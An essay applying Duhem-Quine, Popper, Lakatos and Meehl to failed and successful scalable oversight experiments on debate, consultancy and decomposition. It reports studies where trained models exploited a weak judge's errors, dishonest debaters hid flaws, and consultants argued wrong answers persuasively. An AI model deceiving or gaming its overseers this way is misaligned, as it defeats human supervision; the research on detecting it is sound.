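# Who or what to blame when a scalable oversight experiment fails: auxiliary hypotheses and the Duhem-Quine problem

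## What a debate or decomposition experiment tests

Scalable oversight refers to methods that people or weaker models use to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. These methods are needed because of how developers train current models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training moves the model toward outputs that score well. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when people cannot, the same training produces models that merely sound truthful.

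Researchers test debate and decomposition on a small scale. They take questions with known answers, give a weak judge structured help from a stronger model or a better-informed person, and count how often the judge picks the right answer with and without that help. Some of these experiments have found a clear benefit, and others have found none. When there is no benefit, the idea behind the method may be wrong, or something else the test relied on may have failed. For example, the debaters may have argued poorly, or the judge may not have checked what they said. Philosophers of science call this difficulty in assigning blame the Duhem-Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American logician W. V. O. Quine.

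### Protocols and baselines

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two AI systems, each trying to maximise its chance of winning. Both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge, who is human in this proposal, decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The verdict serves as the reward during training, and afterwards the system can answer without a debate. In the paper's example, two agents advise someone on a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge does not have to weigh every consideration about every destination, because a single line of argument represents the whole tree of possible arguments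 if both sides have picked their best moves.

Decomposition, also called factored cognition, splits a hard question into parts small enough for limited workers to answer and then combines the answers. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research organisation Ought, introduces it with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes at a computer to answer a question, but may hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have fifteen minutes each. Every copy has 100 assistants too, and so on. Decomposition experiments look for the limits of such a tree of workers, most of whom never see the whole problem. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) turns the idea into a training method, iterated amplification, which trains a model on answers that a person has assembled from the model's answers to easier subquestions. This is meant to let a person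 supervise work on, for example, a hundred-page design document by splitting questions about it until each piece depends on a few isolated facts.

The debate or decomposition result then needs a baseline for comparison. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single consultant argues to the judge for an assigned answer, with no opponent. A coin flip decides which answer, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time. They intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge has no reason to trust the only expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that an ordinary user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position. A simpler baseline is direct question answering, where the judge works alone.

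In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger argued that assigning the adviser's answer by coin flip makes the baseline too easy to beat, and proposed letting the adviser choose which answer to argue for. An adviser trained to convince, who knows how convincing the judge would find the best case for each answer, will argue for the right answer whenever its case is more convincing, even if the adviser would prefer to mislead. Under random assignment, the judge still hears the wrong case half the time. One commenter replied that how convincing each case is depends on the protocol. A judge might find a proof that √3 is rational and a proof that it is irrational equally plausible when hearing each alone, and be able to tell which is right only when the two are argued against each other. Another commenter held that the fair comparison for open consultancy is open debate, where a debater also chooses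 its side.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran both open versions with large language models in every role. In open consultancy, the judges were as easily convinced when the consultant had picked the wrong answer as when it had picked the right one. This seems to count against Roger's argument, but the argument assumes consultants trained to be convincing, and these were not. So even in this small dispute about a baseline, a defender can blame the missing training instead of the argument.

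### Duhem's logic, and how far it reaches

Call the core idea H, and call the further assumptions needed to get a prediction out of it, the auxiliary hypotheses, A1 to An. O is the predicted result. The test then has this form:

- If H and A1 and A2 and … and An, then O.
- O did not occur.
- Therefore it is not the case that H and A1 and A2 and … and An.

The conclusion is equivalent to "not H, or not A1, or … or not An". At least one of H, A1, …, An is therefore false, but the failed prediction alone does not show which.

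Duhem illustrated the problem with Foucault's experiment on the speed of light, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* retells. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault built an apparatus to compare the speeds and found that light travels faster in air. Many physicists considered the matter settled, but Duhem argued that the experiment had refuted only the whole system of propositions from which Newton and his successors derived the speed of light in different media. A physicist determined to keep the particle theory could have changed some other part of the system.

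Duhem and Quine drew different conclusions from this. *The Duhem Thesis* (Ariew, 1984) separates two claims that later writers conflated. Duhem held that a failed prediction in theoretical physics leaves open where the error lies, because physicists need further theory to interpret their instruments. He thought the problem need not arise in a science closer to common observation, such as physiology. Quine extended the point to all knowledge and added that anyone can hold any statement true "come what may" by making drastic enough changes elsewhere. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none can keep the belief by deciding that they are on the wrong street or hallucinating. Quine allowed revisions even to the laws of logic. *Underdetermination in Science*, a chapter comparing the two men, finds no such step in Duhem.

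The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected to the stronger claim in 1960. He argued that saving H requires replacing the old auxiliaries A with a non-trivial set R that, together with H, implies what the experimenters observed. Logic does not guarantee that such an R exists, so H's defenders have to find one in each case. Ariew judges that this objection counts against Quine's claim but not Duhem's, since Duhem never promised that a rescue would succeed. Quine largely conceded the point, writing to Grünbaum that the thesis as he had used it was "probably trivial".

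Even Duhem's modest version of the thesis raises a problem for oversight experiments, whether or not one accepts his restriction to physics (most later philosophers have dropped it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A debate study has instruments in his sense. The judge is one, because researchers infer the quality of the protocol from the judge's verdicts and need beliefs about the judge to do so. Grünbaum's point puts a burden on anyone who offers an excuse for a failed experiment. "The debaters were too weak" becomes an R only when someone says how weak, in measurable terms, and shows that the core idea predicts no benefit with debaters of that strength.

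In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. Debate beat open consultancy on three of the five pairings. On those three, the critic (the debater who checks the proposed answer) was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge verified what the critic said. Neither condition held on the other two pairings. This gives a specific, checkable explanation of why debate failed on those two, which they offer as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

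Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take out the wheels and examine them one by one. Experimenters in machine learning fall somewhere between the two. They can replace the judge and rerun the study overnight, but a stronger judge also narrows the gap between judge and debaters that the study was meant to examine.

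### The conjunction written out

In a hypothetical experiment, a team has two copies of a strong model defend opposite answers over three rounds before a weaker model acting as judge. The judge answers 200 two-option questions under debate and another 200 under open consultancy. The team predicts that debate will raise the judge's accuracy by five percentage points and that the difference will be statistically significant, but accuracy is 71% with debate and 70% without. This is a null result, meaning that the study finds no reliable difference between the protocol and its baseline. The prediction depended on H, "debate helps a weak judge reach the truth", and also on the following auxiliary hypotheses.

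| Auxiliary | What the team assumed |
|---|---|
| A1. Debater skill | The strong model can find the best evidence for a true answer and the flaw in a false one. |
| A2. Judge skill | The judge can follow the arguments and tell a sound rebuttal from an empty one. |
| A3. Judge effort | The judge checks the debaters' claims and does not just defer to them. |
| A4. Task | The judge cannot already answer the questions alone, and argument can help with them. |
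| A5. Number of turns | Three rounds give the decisive point time to surface. |
| A6. Baseline | Open consultancy is a fair picture of oversight without debate. |
| A7. Sample size | 400 questions are enough to reveal a five-point gain. |
| A8. Answer labels | The answer key is correct. |

Several of these factors have visibly affected results. Debater skill mattered in the experiments by Michael and colleagues. With human debaters, judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy, but the difference disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judge effort matters even when debate succeeds. In a third of the mistakes in their human debates, the judge had stopped before the debaters could answer the judge's final line of reasoning.

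The number of debate turns has mattered in one setting but not in another. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttal rounds and saw no measurable change in the judge's performance. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on debate and found that an extra round made up for a weaker judge.

The same data can count as a success or a null result, depending on the baseline. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, debate beat ordinary consultancy on every task. On tasks where the debaters and judge saw the same material, debate had little or no advantage over a judge answering alone.

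The premises only make O probable, so the logical schema does not fit exactly. Suppose debate raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. With 200 independent questions in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, and the imaginary team would get a significant result only about one time in five. To get one four times in five, it would need roughly 1,250 questions per condition, though using the same questions in both conditions usually lowers that number. Even with enough questions for that, a null result can occur when every item on the list is true.

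If a fraction *e* of the labels in a two-option answer key are wrong at random, the measured gap between two conditions is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, so a key with one error in ten turns a true five-point gain into four. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks before choosing theirs and set most aside because models had nearly solved them or the labels were noisy.

The prediction in a decomposition study assumes that workers are competent at small tasks, the tree is large enough for the problem, subquestions carry the context their readers need, and the answers are combined soundly. It also assumes that the question can be decomposed at all. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists which tasks decompose usefully as an open question, so it is hard to say whether this last assumption is an auxiliary or part of the core idea. An indivisible question is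 a bad choice of task if the claim is that some questions can be decomposed, but it counts against the claim that decomposition can supervise whatever advanced systems do.

### Three claims under the name "debate works"

H in the imaginary study is similarly ambiguous, because "debate works" can mean at least three things and an experiment seldom tests them all.

**The optimal-play claim** is that honesty wins when both sides play perfectly. This is a theorem for an idealised judge. Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm J that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. A judge who answers alone can settle the questions in the class P. If one agent may first offer a supporting statement *x*, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* such that J(*q*, *x*) accepts", which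 make up the class NP. If an opponent may then reply, the form becomes "there is an *x* such that for every reply *y*, J(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts", so the first agent wins if it has a statement that no reply defeats. If the two alternate for a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

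Counting primes illustrates how debate can let a weak judge settle a hard question. Alice states how many primes there are below some very large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the two half-counts is also false, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, and they repeat the process until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

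No experiment can refute this theorem. A null result can only be evidence about whether its assumptions hold in practice. The obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater hides an error where an honest one cannot find it, is a reason to doubt those assumptions. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only". Their one machine experiment achieved near-optimal play by keeping everything else very small. Two programs claimed different labels for a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a fixed classifier, choosing each pixel by an extensive search. The classifier was 59.4% accurate with six random pixels and 88.9% accurate with six pixels chosen in debate.

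**The judging claim** is that true answers are easier to defend than false ones before the judges we actually have. Irving and colleagues state it as "harder to lie than to refute a lie" and say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. The claim could fail if judges believe what they want to hear or lose track of a long exchange. Most published experiments, with human debaters or existing models prompted to argue, bear on this claim.

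**The training claim** is that rewarding models for winning debates makes them more accurate. It depends on everything a training run needs, including stability. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that would prevent this, in which both agents learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies through lack of practice, and then one returns to lying and wins for a while. Kenton and colleagues tested the training claim in 2026 on competition-style mathematics problems. A model trained on a weaker judge's verdicts peaked at 72.6% accuracy on new problems when the judge saw only its solution, and at 74.7% when a critic argued against the solution first. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or 45%. The difference was larger later in training, when the model without a critic learned to exploit the judge's errors and lost accuracy, while the debate-trained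 model kept most of its gains.

These claims can fail separately. The judging claim could be true of human audiences even if training got stuck in Irving's cycle and produced nothing. Or a study of untrained debaters could find no benefit, and training could later produce one by making the debaters better at finding flaws. Kenton and colleagues (2024) state that the theory offers guarantees only for debaters trained until they converge, and they treat their own tests of prompted models as a proxy. Elasky and colleagues likewise describe their study as a test of a "narrower prerequisite" for the safety argument. A null result from either design is evidence about the judging claim for the debaters and judges tested. How far it applies to the training claim depends on a further assumption, that prompted debaters resemble trained ones.

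### Successes rest on auxiliaries too

When O occurs, the result supports the whole conjunction, and a different conjunction without H may predict O just as well. For example, two debaters quoting from a story the judge has not read may help simply because they reveal more of it than one consultant would. Michael and colleagues guarded against this by doubling the consultant's allowance of text and quotations, so that each round contained as much material as a round of debate. Even so, Elasky and colleagues note that in this line of work debate's advantage weakens once the judge can read the passage, which suggests that part of the gain came from retrieving evidence.

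The choice of judge can determine which protocol looks better in an experiment. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step toward a consensus. This procedure outperformed debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but fell behind it by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges.

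The 2026 training result depended on limiting the critic's turns to 150 words. In preliminary runs without the limit, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Had Kenton and colleagues stopped there, they would have had a failed debate experiment and an untested excuse that the critiques were too long. They tested the excuse by adding the limit, and it held, though they acknowledge that 150 words are sometimes too few for the critic to help the judge.

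## The view that a null result should count against the idea

Kenton and colleagues turned an excuse into a prediction that could have failed by capping the critic at 150 words. Falsificationists want researchers to test every excuse this way, and to count a null result against the core idea until some excuse has passed its own test.

### Popper on rescues, Mayo on severity

The philosopher Karl Popper (1959), in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, concedes that anyone determined to keep a theory can always find a way. They can add an ad hoc hypothesis, meaning one that serves only to remove the conflict with the evidence, redefine a term, or question the competence of the experimenter or the theorist. Popper calls the objection that such moves are always open "incontestable". Since logic does not rule them out, he asks scientists to decide against using them.

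Popper's rule is that scientists should accept a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable, so that the system rules out more than before. Grünbaum required only that the rescued theory imply what the experimenters had already seen. Suppose a debate study finds no benefit and defenders of debate reply that the judges had too little time. "Debate helps judges who have enough time" is compatible with any null result, because the judges may always have needed longer. By contrast, "Debate adds at least five points when judges have twenty minutes per question, and nothing when they have seven" rules out results that a team could look for.

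Popper's example of a bad rescue was FitzGerald and Lorentz's proposal that moving bodies contract, which they made to explain why Michelson and Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. Popper first wrote that the proposal had no falsifiable consequences. He later added a note accepting Grünbaum's correction that it did have some, though fewer than special relativity. So rescues can be more or less ad hoc, including those offered for failed oversight experiments.

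Even Popper does not reject a theory over a few stray observations. He requires a reproducible effect, described by a low-level hypothesis that has itself survived testing. For debate, that hypothesis might be "lay judges do no better with a debate than with open consultancy on questions outside their expertise". The 2022 null results on reading comprehension and the later ones in other subjects would together count as a refutation only if a single hypothesis of this kind described them all.

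The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, says that a hypothesis passes a severe test if the results fit it and the test would very probably have given a worse fit had the hypothesis been false. In her summary of *Severe Testing* (2019), she says that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if scientists keep it after doing little or nothing that would have refuted it.

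Mayo holds excuses to the same standard. In one of her examples, a study finds no more lung cancer among people exposed to a substance than among others. A researcher who believes in the risk searches the data and finds that the exposed group took more vitamins, which might have cancelled the harm. This explanation fits the data, but the researcher would probably have found some compensating factor even if the substance were harmless. The same objection applies if the researcher drops lung cancer and reports a difference in cholesterol instead. The equivalent in an oversight study is to blame whichever auxiliary hypothesis looks weakest once the results are in, or to report a benefit in whichever subgroup shows one.

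She also draws a different lesson from Duhem's comparison with the doctor. A doctor can test for strep throat without first listing every other possible illness. Experimenters can likewise give one suspected factor every chance to produce the anomaly. If the anomaly does not appear, they have blocked that excuse, and the burden of proof is on whoever proposed it. A team that blames a failed debate experiment on weak debaters could take a debate experiment that worked, weaken the debaters, and check whether the benefit disappears.

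Larry Laudan (1997) found Mayo's approach more promising than the Bayesian one, but warned that she "risks solving not Duhem's problem but quite a different one". The two problems certainly differ in oversight research, where a severe test might establish that the judges had too little time but leave open whether debate would have helped them if they had had more time.

### Why imprecise results make rescue cheap

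Both standards work best when theories predict definite quantities. In 1919, astronomers used a solar eclipse to measure how much light bends as it passes the sun. Einstein's law predicted twice the deflection that Newton's did, so anyone defending Newton needed another factor large enough to explain the difference.

The claim that debate helps doesn't specify by how much. The imaginary study of 400 questions had a standard error of about 4.5 points, so its one-point gain is compatible with anything from an eight-point loss to a ten-point gain. A defender can reply that the benefit is real but small, or that it would grow with better debaters, and the data are consistent with both replies.

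*Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences* (2026) traces this difficulty to the auxiliaries. Physicists can take their apparatus apart and calibrate it on objects whose properties they already know. In social-science experiments, the task, conditions and rules serve as the apparatus, and researchers have few established results to check them against. Oversight experiments have a similar problem, because no one has a protocol that reliably helps human judges. With such a protocol, a team could first confirm that its set-up can detect help.

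### A null result from 106 people

The experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is less open than most to this kind of reply. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, and recruited enough people for a 90% chance of detecting a gain of about eight percentage points. The 106 participants, all freelancers in the United Kingdom, each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language.

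For each question, participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right (it was right on 75% of the questions). Half of them also received guidelines, a list GPT-4 had written of six things to look up to help check its answer. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, the most important guidelines were to find the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options. Everyone then searched the web for about twenty minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final probability.

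Accuracy was 73% with the guidelines and 74% without them (p = 0.19). The two other registered measures, which used the probability that participants gave to the right answer, showed no significant difference either. In a registered secondary analysis, participants with the guidelines improved a little less between their first and final judgments, which suggests slight harm.

The result is more precise than the planned power suggests. With about 53 people in each group and the spread of scores that Recchia and colleagues report, the standard error of the difference is roughly one point. A gain of more than about two points is therefore hard to reconcile with the data, at least for similar participants on these 48 questions. Participants would have scored 75% if they had accepted GPT-4's answer every time.

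When GPT-4 was wrong, participants in both groups became more confident in its answer after their research. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The participants' explanations support this reading, since several took the absence of anything contradicting GPT-4 as a reason to believe it. Participants with the guidelines moved just as far toward GPT-4's wrong answers as those without them, and less far toward its right ones. Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation, because the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones on which untrained searchers tend to find misleading pages.

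A supporter of the guidelines could find another excuse in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, by arguing that poor incentives had hidden the guidelines' value. After the first of two waves of participants, the researchers revised the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer, neither of which they had planned at the start. The guidelines lowered accuracy from 74% to 72% in the first wave (p = 0.027), while in the second, accuracy was 75% with guidelines and 74% without. The second wave gives the argument about incentives little support, since the difference was not significant, the comparison was exploratory, and only 39 people took part.

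### Whether the guidelines were to blame

Recchia and colleagues write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They tested simple protocols on two-option questions with lay participants, not multi-turn debate. Limiting the conclusion in this way is reasonable rather than ad hoc, because the theory of debate makes no prediction about lists of things to look up. The results do count heavily against the narrower claim that GPT-4's guidelines help lay people catch GPT-4's errors.

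They also offer reasons why the narrower claim failed. The best-supported reason is that the guidelines were not very good. For each of the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, a subject expert judged which guidelines would probably lead a non-expert toward the right answer. On average, the experts approved only 39% of the guidelines, and 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

This check was independent of the result in one respect, since the experts judged the text of the guidelines rather than the participants' performance, and they did not see GPT-4's priority ratings. The timing also matters, because a low rating would be a warning that the experiment might fail if it were obtained beforehand, but a diagnosis if it were obtained afterwards.

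The interpretation of the ratings is less independent of the result. A score of 39% can explain the result away only if someone has said how good guidelines need to be, and the ratings do not settle that. The average question came with more than two helpful guidelines out of six, and every question had at least one. Recchia and colleagues mention the latter when describing their materials, but when explaining the result they call the guidelines "only of middling quality". If accuracy had gone up, they could have cited the same ratings as evidence that the guidelines were sound.

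Giving a third group guidelines written by experts would have tested the excuse in the way Mayo recommends. If those participants had also failed to improve, the quality of the guidelines could not have been the main obstacle. If they had improved, the excuse would have been right, but the protocol as tested would still have failed. The aim was to use a model to check its own answers, so GPT-4 had to write the guidelines, and their quality was part of what the experiment tested.

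An earlier experiment by the same team shows how hard it is to test an excuse cleanly. In it, 192 people each asked GPT-3.5 about four difficult two-option questions. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. These participants reached 73% accuracy and the others 69%, while the model alone scored 75%. The arguments brought no significant overall benefit. Recchia and colleagues listed several possible reasons, including uncommitted participants, too little time (a median of seven minutes per question) and no outside sources.

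Their main experiment addressed all three, with better-paid and more carefully selected participants, twenty minutes per question and access to the web. It also found no benefit. This weakens those excuses but does not rule them out, because the team had also replaced the paired arguments with guidelines. Uygun Tunc (2026) argues that replications make a test more severe by testing specific auxiliary assumptions. A replication that kept the paired arguments and changed only the time would have done this.

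The earlier experiment also produced a promising result. On the questions that the model got wrong, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not (p < 0.001). Oversight matters most on these questions, and Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024 with models as judges. But the analysis was exploratory, like the switch from lung cancer to cholesterol, and the main experiment could not test the result because it no longer used the arguments.

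### The same problem with a positive result

Recchia and colleagues were partly responding to an apparent success. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could get reliable answers from an unreliable assistant by talking to it. They used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is better at the task than the participants but worse than experts. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, people scored 57% alone and 75% with the model, which scored 66% at best by itself. On QuALITY, which has questions about stories too long to read in full within the five-minute limit, people scored 49% alone and 77% with the model, which scored 67% by itself.

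This result also depends on auxiliary hypotheses. For each of the two tasks, Bowman and colleagues recruited five people and excluded one because that person had outscored the model without help, which broke the assumption behind sandwiching. They acknowledge that these exclusions made it harder to observe cases in which the model's help is useless. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which no one could do when supervising a model on truly open questions.

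Participants credited the MMLU gain to tactics such as cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation: people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one turn with the model, and a replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

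A rough calculation shows how much deference alone could raise people's scores. Suppose people know 43% of the MMLU answers and guess among the four options on the rest, which gives their unaided score of 57%. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 66% of those questions, they would score about 80% without checking any arguments, which is more than the 75% they achieved. The estimate is generous, because questions that people cannot answer are probably harder for the model too. But this strategy can beat both person and model only while each knows things the other does not, so its advantage disappears as models improve.

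The transcripts alone are weak evidence for this explanation. People probably talk to a model for longer when a question is hard, so long conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if cross-examination helped. The experiment with 192 people is a better test. Its questions were so difficult that participants scored only 55% unaided, close to chance. Its instructions included the tactics that Bowman's participants had recommended. If those tactics caused the earlier gain, participants should have beaten the model, but they scored 71% overall, below the model's 75%. The comparison is imperfect because the model, the participants and the number of answer options all differed from the earlier experiment.

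Deference does not explain the gain on QuALITY, where participants had no prior knowledge of the stories. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on that task. Bowman's participants said they used the model to find passages that they then checked against the story, so the gain may reflect real verification, aided by a searchable text.

### The open-consultancy bar

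Debate had beaten consultants who argue for the wrong answer half the time, but that is an easier test. Recchia and colleagues wrote that they were "not aware of any publicly reported test" in which an oversight protocol beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. Their statement covers only the results they knew of, and a single published counterexample would overturn it.

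None of the three studies meets the requirement of having both human judges and open consultancy. Michael and colleagues used human judges without open consultancy, while Kenton and colleagues (2024) and, more recently, Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy without human judges.

As models improve, a null result from a small study also becomes weaker evidence against a protocol. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, which left a protocol up to 25 points to gain over simply deferring to it. If a consultant is right 97% of the time, only three points remain. A protocol that halved the judge's errors would then raise accuracy from 97% to 98.5%, and a study would need about 1,500 independent questions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If accuracy started at 75%, about 150 questions per condition would be enough to detect a halving of errors.

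Like Kenton and colleagues, Recchia and colleagues did not train their consultant to persuade, and even this milder baseline proved difficult to beat reliably.

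## The view that an idea may be protected while it predicts new facts

The philosopher Imre Lakatos shared Popper's dislike of empty excuses but thought that Popper's rules would have made scientists abandon good theories. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, astronomers already knew that it could not fully explain the moon's motion. Newton's followers kept it anyway, and it became one of the most successful theories in physics. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) uses this example to argue that all theories are "born refuted and die refuted". Since every theory faces contrary evidence, he judged scientists by whether the theory they protect predicts new facts.

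### The hard core and the protective belt

Lakatos gave the full account in a long chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, published in 1970. He appraises research programmes, which are series of theories built around the same central claims, or "hard core". In Newton's programme, the hard core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Around it is a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses about such things as telescopes, atmospheric refraction and the number of planets. When a prediction fails, Newtonians change something in the belt rather than the core, following a rule Lakatos calls the "negative heuristic". Scientists choose to adopt this rule, and they may have to drop it if the programme stops predicting anything new.

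A programme also has a positive heuristic, a rough plan for improving the belt without waiting for failures. In Lakatos's reconstruction, Newton began with one point-like planet moving round a fixed, point-like sun. His own third law ruled this out, because the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave them size, made them spin and let them pull on one another. He began to worry about the observations only after that. Evidence against the early models would have taught him little, because he must have known that they were false and roughly how he would replace them.

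Lakatos allows this protection only if each change to the belt predicts some fact that scientists did not expect. A change that does so is theoretically progressive. If observations then confirm some of what it predicts, it is empirically progressive too. Scientists can check the first requirement by working out what the new version implies, but the second may take decades, and Lakatos asks for confirmation only "every now and then". A programme that meets both requirements is progressive, and one that does not is degenerating.

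### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its calculated orbit. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law and blamed the assumption that no unknown body was pulling on the planet. He calculated where such a body would have to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position.

In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same reasoning on Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves further each century than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc on modern figures. Le Verrier suggested that unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit was responsible, perhaps a planet, which soon became known as Vulcan. Several observers reported seeing it, but none of the sightings were confirmed, and decades of searching during solar eclipses found nothing. In 1915 Einstein's general theory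 of relativity explained Mercury's motion without an extra planet.

Before anyone searched for Vulcan, it was as reasonable a proposal as Neptune had been. The same astronomer had proposed both planets, each proposal made Newton's theory more testable, and Neptune's discovery gave astronomers an extra reason to take Vulcan seriously. Popper's rule would have allowed both. In Lakatos's terms, both were theoretically progressive, but only Neptune was empirically progressive. The form of an excuse for a failed prediction can therefore show whether the excuse deserves a test, but not whether it is true.

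In his *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos also imagined a longer series of rescues. A planet strays from its predicted path, and a Newtonian proposes that an unseen planet is disturbing it. When astronomers cannot find the unseen planet, the Newtonian proposes that a cloud hides it. When a satellite detects no cloud, the Newtonian suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, but a second satellite detects no such field. Finding the planet, the cloud or the field would have been a triumph for Newton's theory. After the last failure, someone either proposes another hypothesis or the episode is forgotten in "the dusty volumes of periodicals".

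A defender of debate could offer a similar series of excuses: first the debaters were too weak to find the flaws in a false answer, then stronger debaters confused the judge, and then a better judge could answer the questions alone, so debate had nothing to add. Each excuse can be tested, and a defender who tests them all meets Popper's standards, but the series is still degenerating if every test fails.

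Most predictions assume that nothing else interferes, an assumption philosophers call a *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") clause. Lakatos's 1970 chapter explains that scientists can test this clause severely by listing the factors that might have interfered and checking for each one. The more factors they rule out, the harder it becomes to blame interference for a failed prediction. Lakatos still thought it very risky to conclude that nothing had interfered, because the decisive factor may be one that nobody has thought of.

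### What a theory must earn first

In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), the American psychologist Paul Meehl calls this kind of protection a "Lakatosian defence". He considers it rational only if the theory already has "money in the bank" and shows no clear signs of degenerating. A theory earns this credit by predicting things that would be a "damn strange coincidence" if it were badly wrong. A weather theory earns almost no credit for predicting rain next April, more for naming the five days on which rain will fall, and a great deal for giving the amount for each day. When a prediction is that precise, even a near miss earns some credit.

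In a passage that *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* quotes, Meehl also rules out adjustments that are ad hoc in any of three ways, which come from Lakatos. An adjustment is ad hoc if it predicts nothing new, if it predicts something new that turns out false, or if it succeeds but has no connection with the programme's central idea.

Meehl was especially critical of theories that predict only the direction of an effect, because in psychology almost everything is correlated with almost everything else. Among thousands of people who took a well-known personality questionnaire, men and women differed significantly on 507 of its 550 items. With enough data, even a worthless theory has a fair chance of predicting the direction of a difference correctly.

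"Debate raises accuracy" is a prediction of this kind. Giving a judge any extra text about a question will probably move accuracy a little one way or the other. Meehl recommended comparing the size of a theory's error with the range of values that were possible beforehand. If a protocol could plausibly change accuracy by between −25 and +25 points, a prediction of "some gain" covers half of that range, while a prediction of a gain between 5 and 10 points covers a tenth of it. If the gain is 12 points, the vague prediction is correct and the precise one is wrong by 2 points, or 4% of the range, but the precise one still deserves more credit on Meehl's approach.

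By this standard, debate earns some credit, but not much. The complexity theorem earns none, because no observation could have contradicted it. The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits earns some, because accuracy rose sharply even though a program trying to mislead the classifier chose half of the revealed pixels. The ten-point gain with human debaters and the gain from training on mathematics problems also count, though the theory predicted only their direction. This record justifies some effort to explain a failure, particularly in a setting close to one where debate has worked, but not a long series of rescues like the one in Lakatos's story.

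### Four questions for an excuse

Neither Lakatos nor Meehl wrote about AI oversight, and researchers who study debate do not usually describe their work in these terms. But the two men's criteria suggest four questions to ask when someone blames an auxiliary hypothesis for a failed study.

1. **Did anyone doubt the auxiliary before the result?** A late excuse may still be correct, since Le Verrier proposed Neptune only after Uranus had strayed. But a culprit chosen afterwards may fit only by chance, like the vitamins in Mayo's example.
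2. **Can researchers test it separately?** Galle could look for Neptune without measuring Uranus again. In the same way, a team can give debaters a set of false answers and count how many flaws they find, without involving a judge.
3. **Does blaming it predict where the protocol will work?** "The judge was too weak" becomes a prediction once someone says how strong a judge has to be.
4. **Has anyone confirmed that prediction?** The confirmation has to come from cases other than the ones that suggested the excuse.

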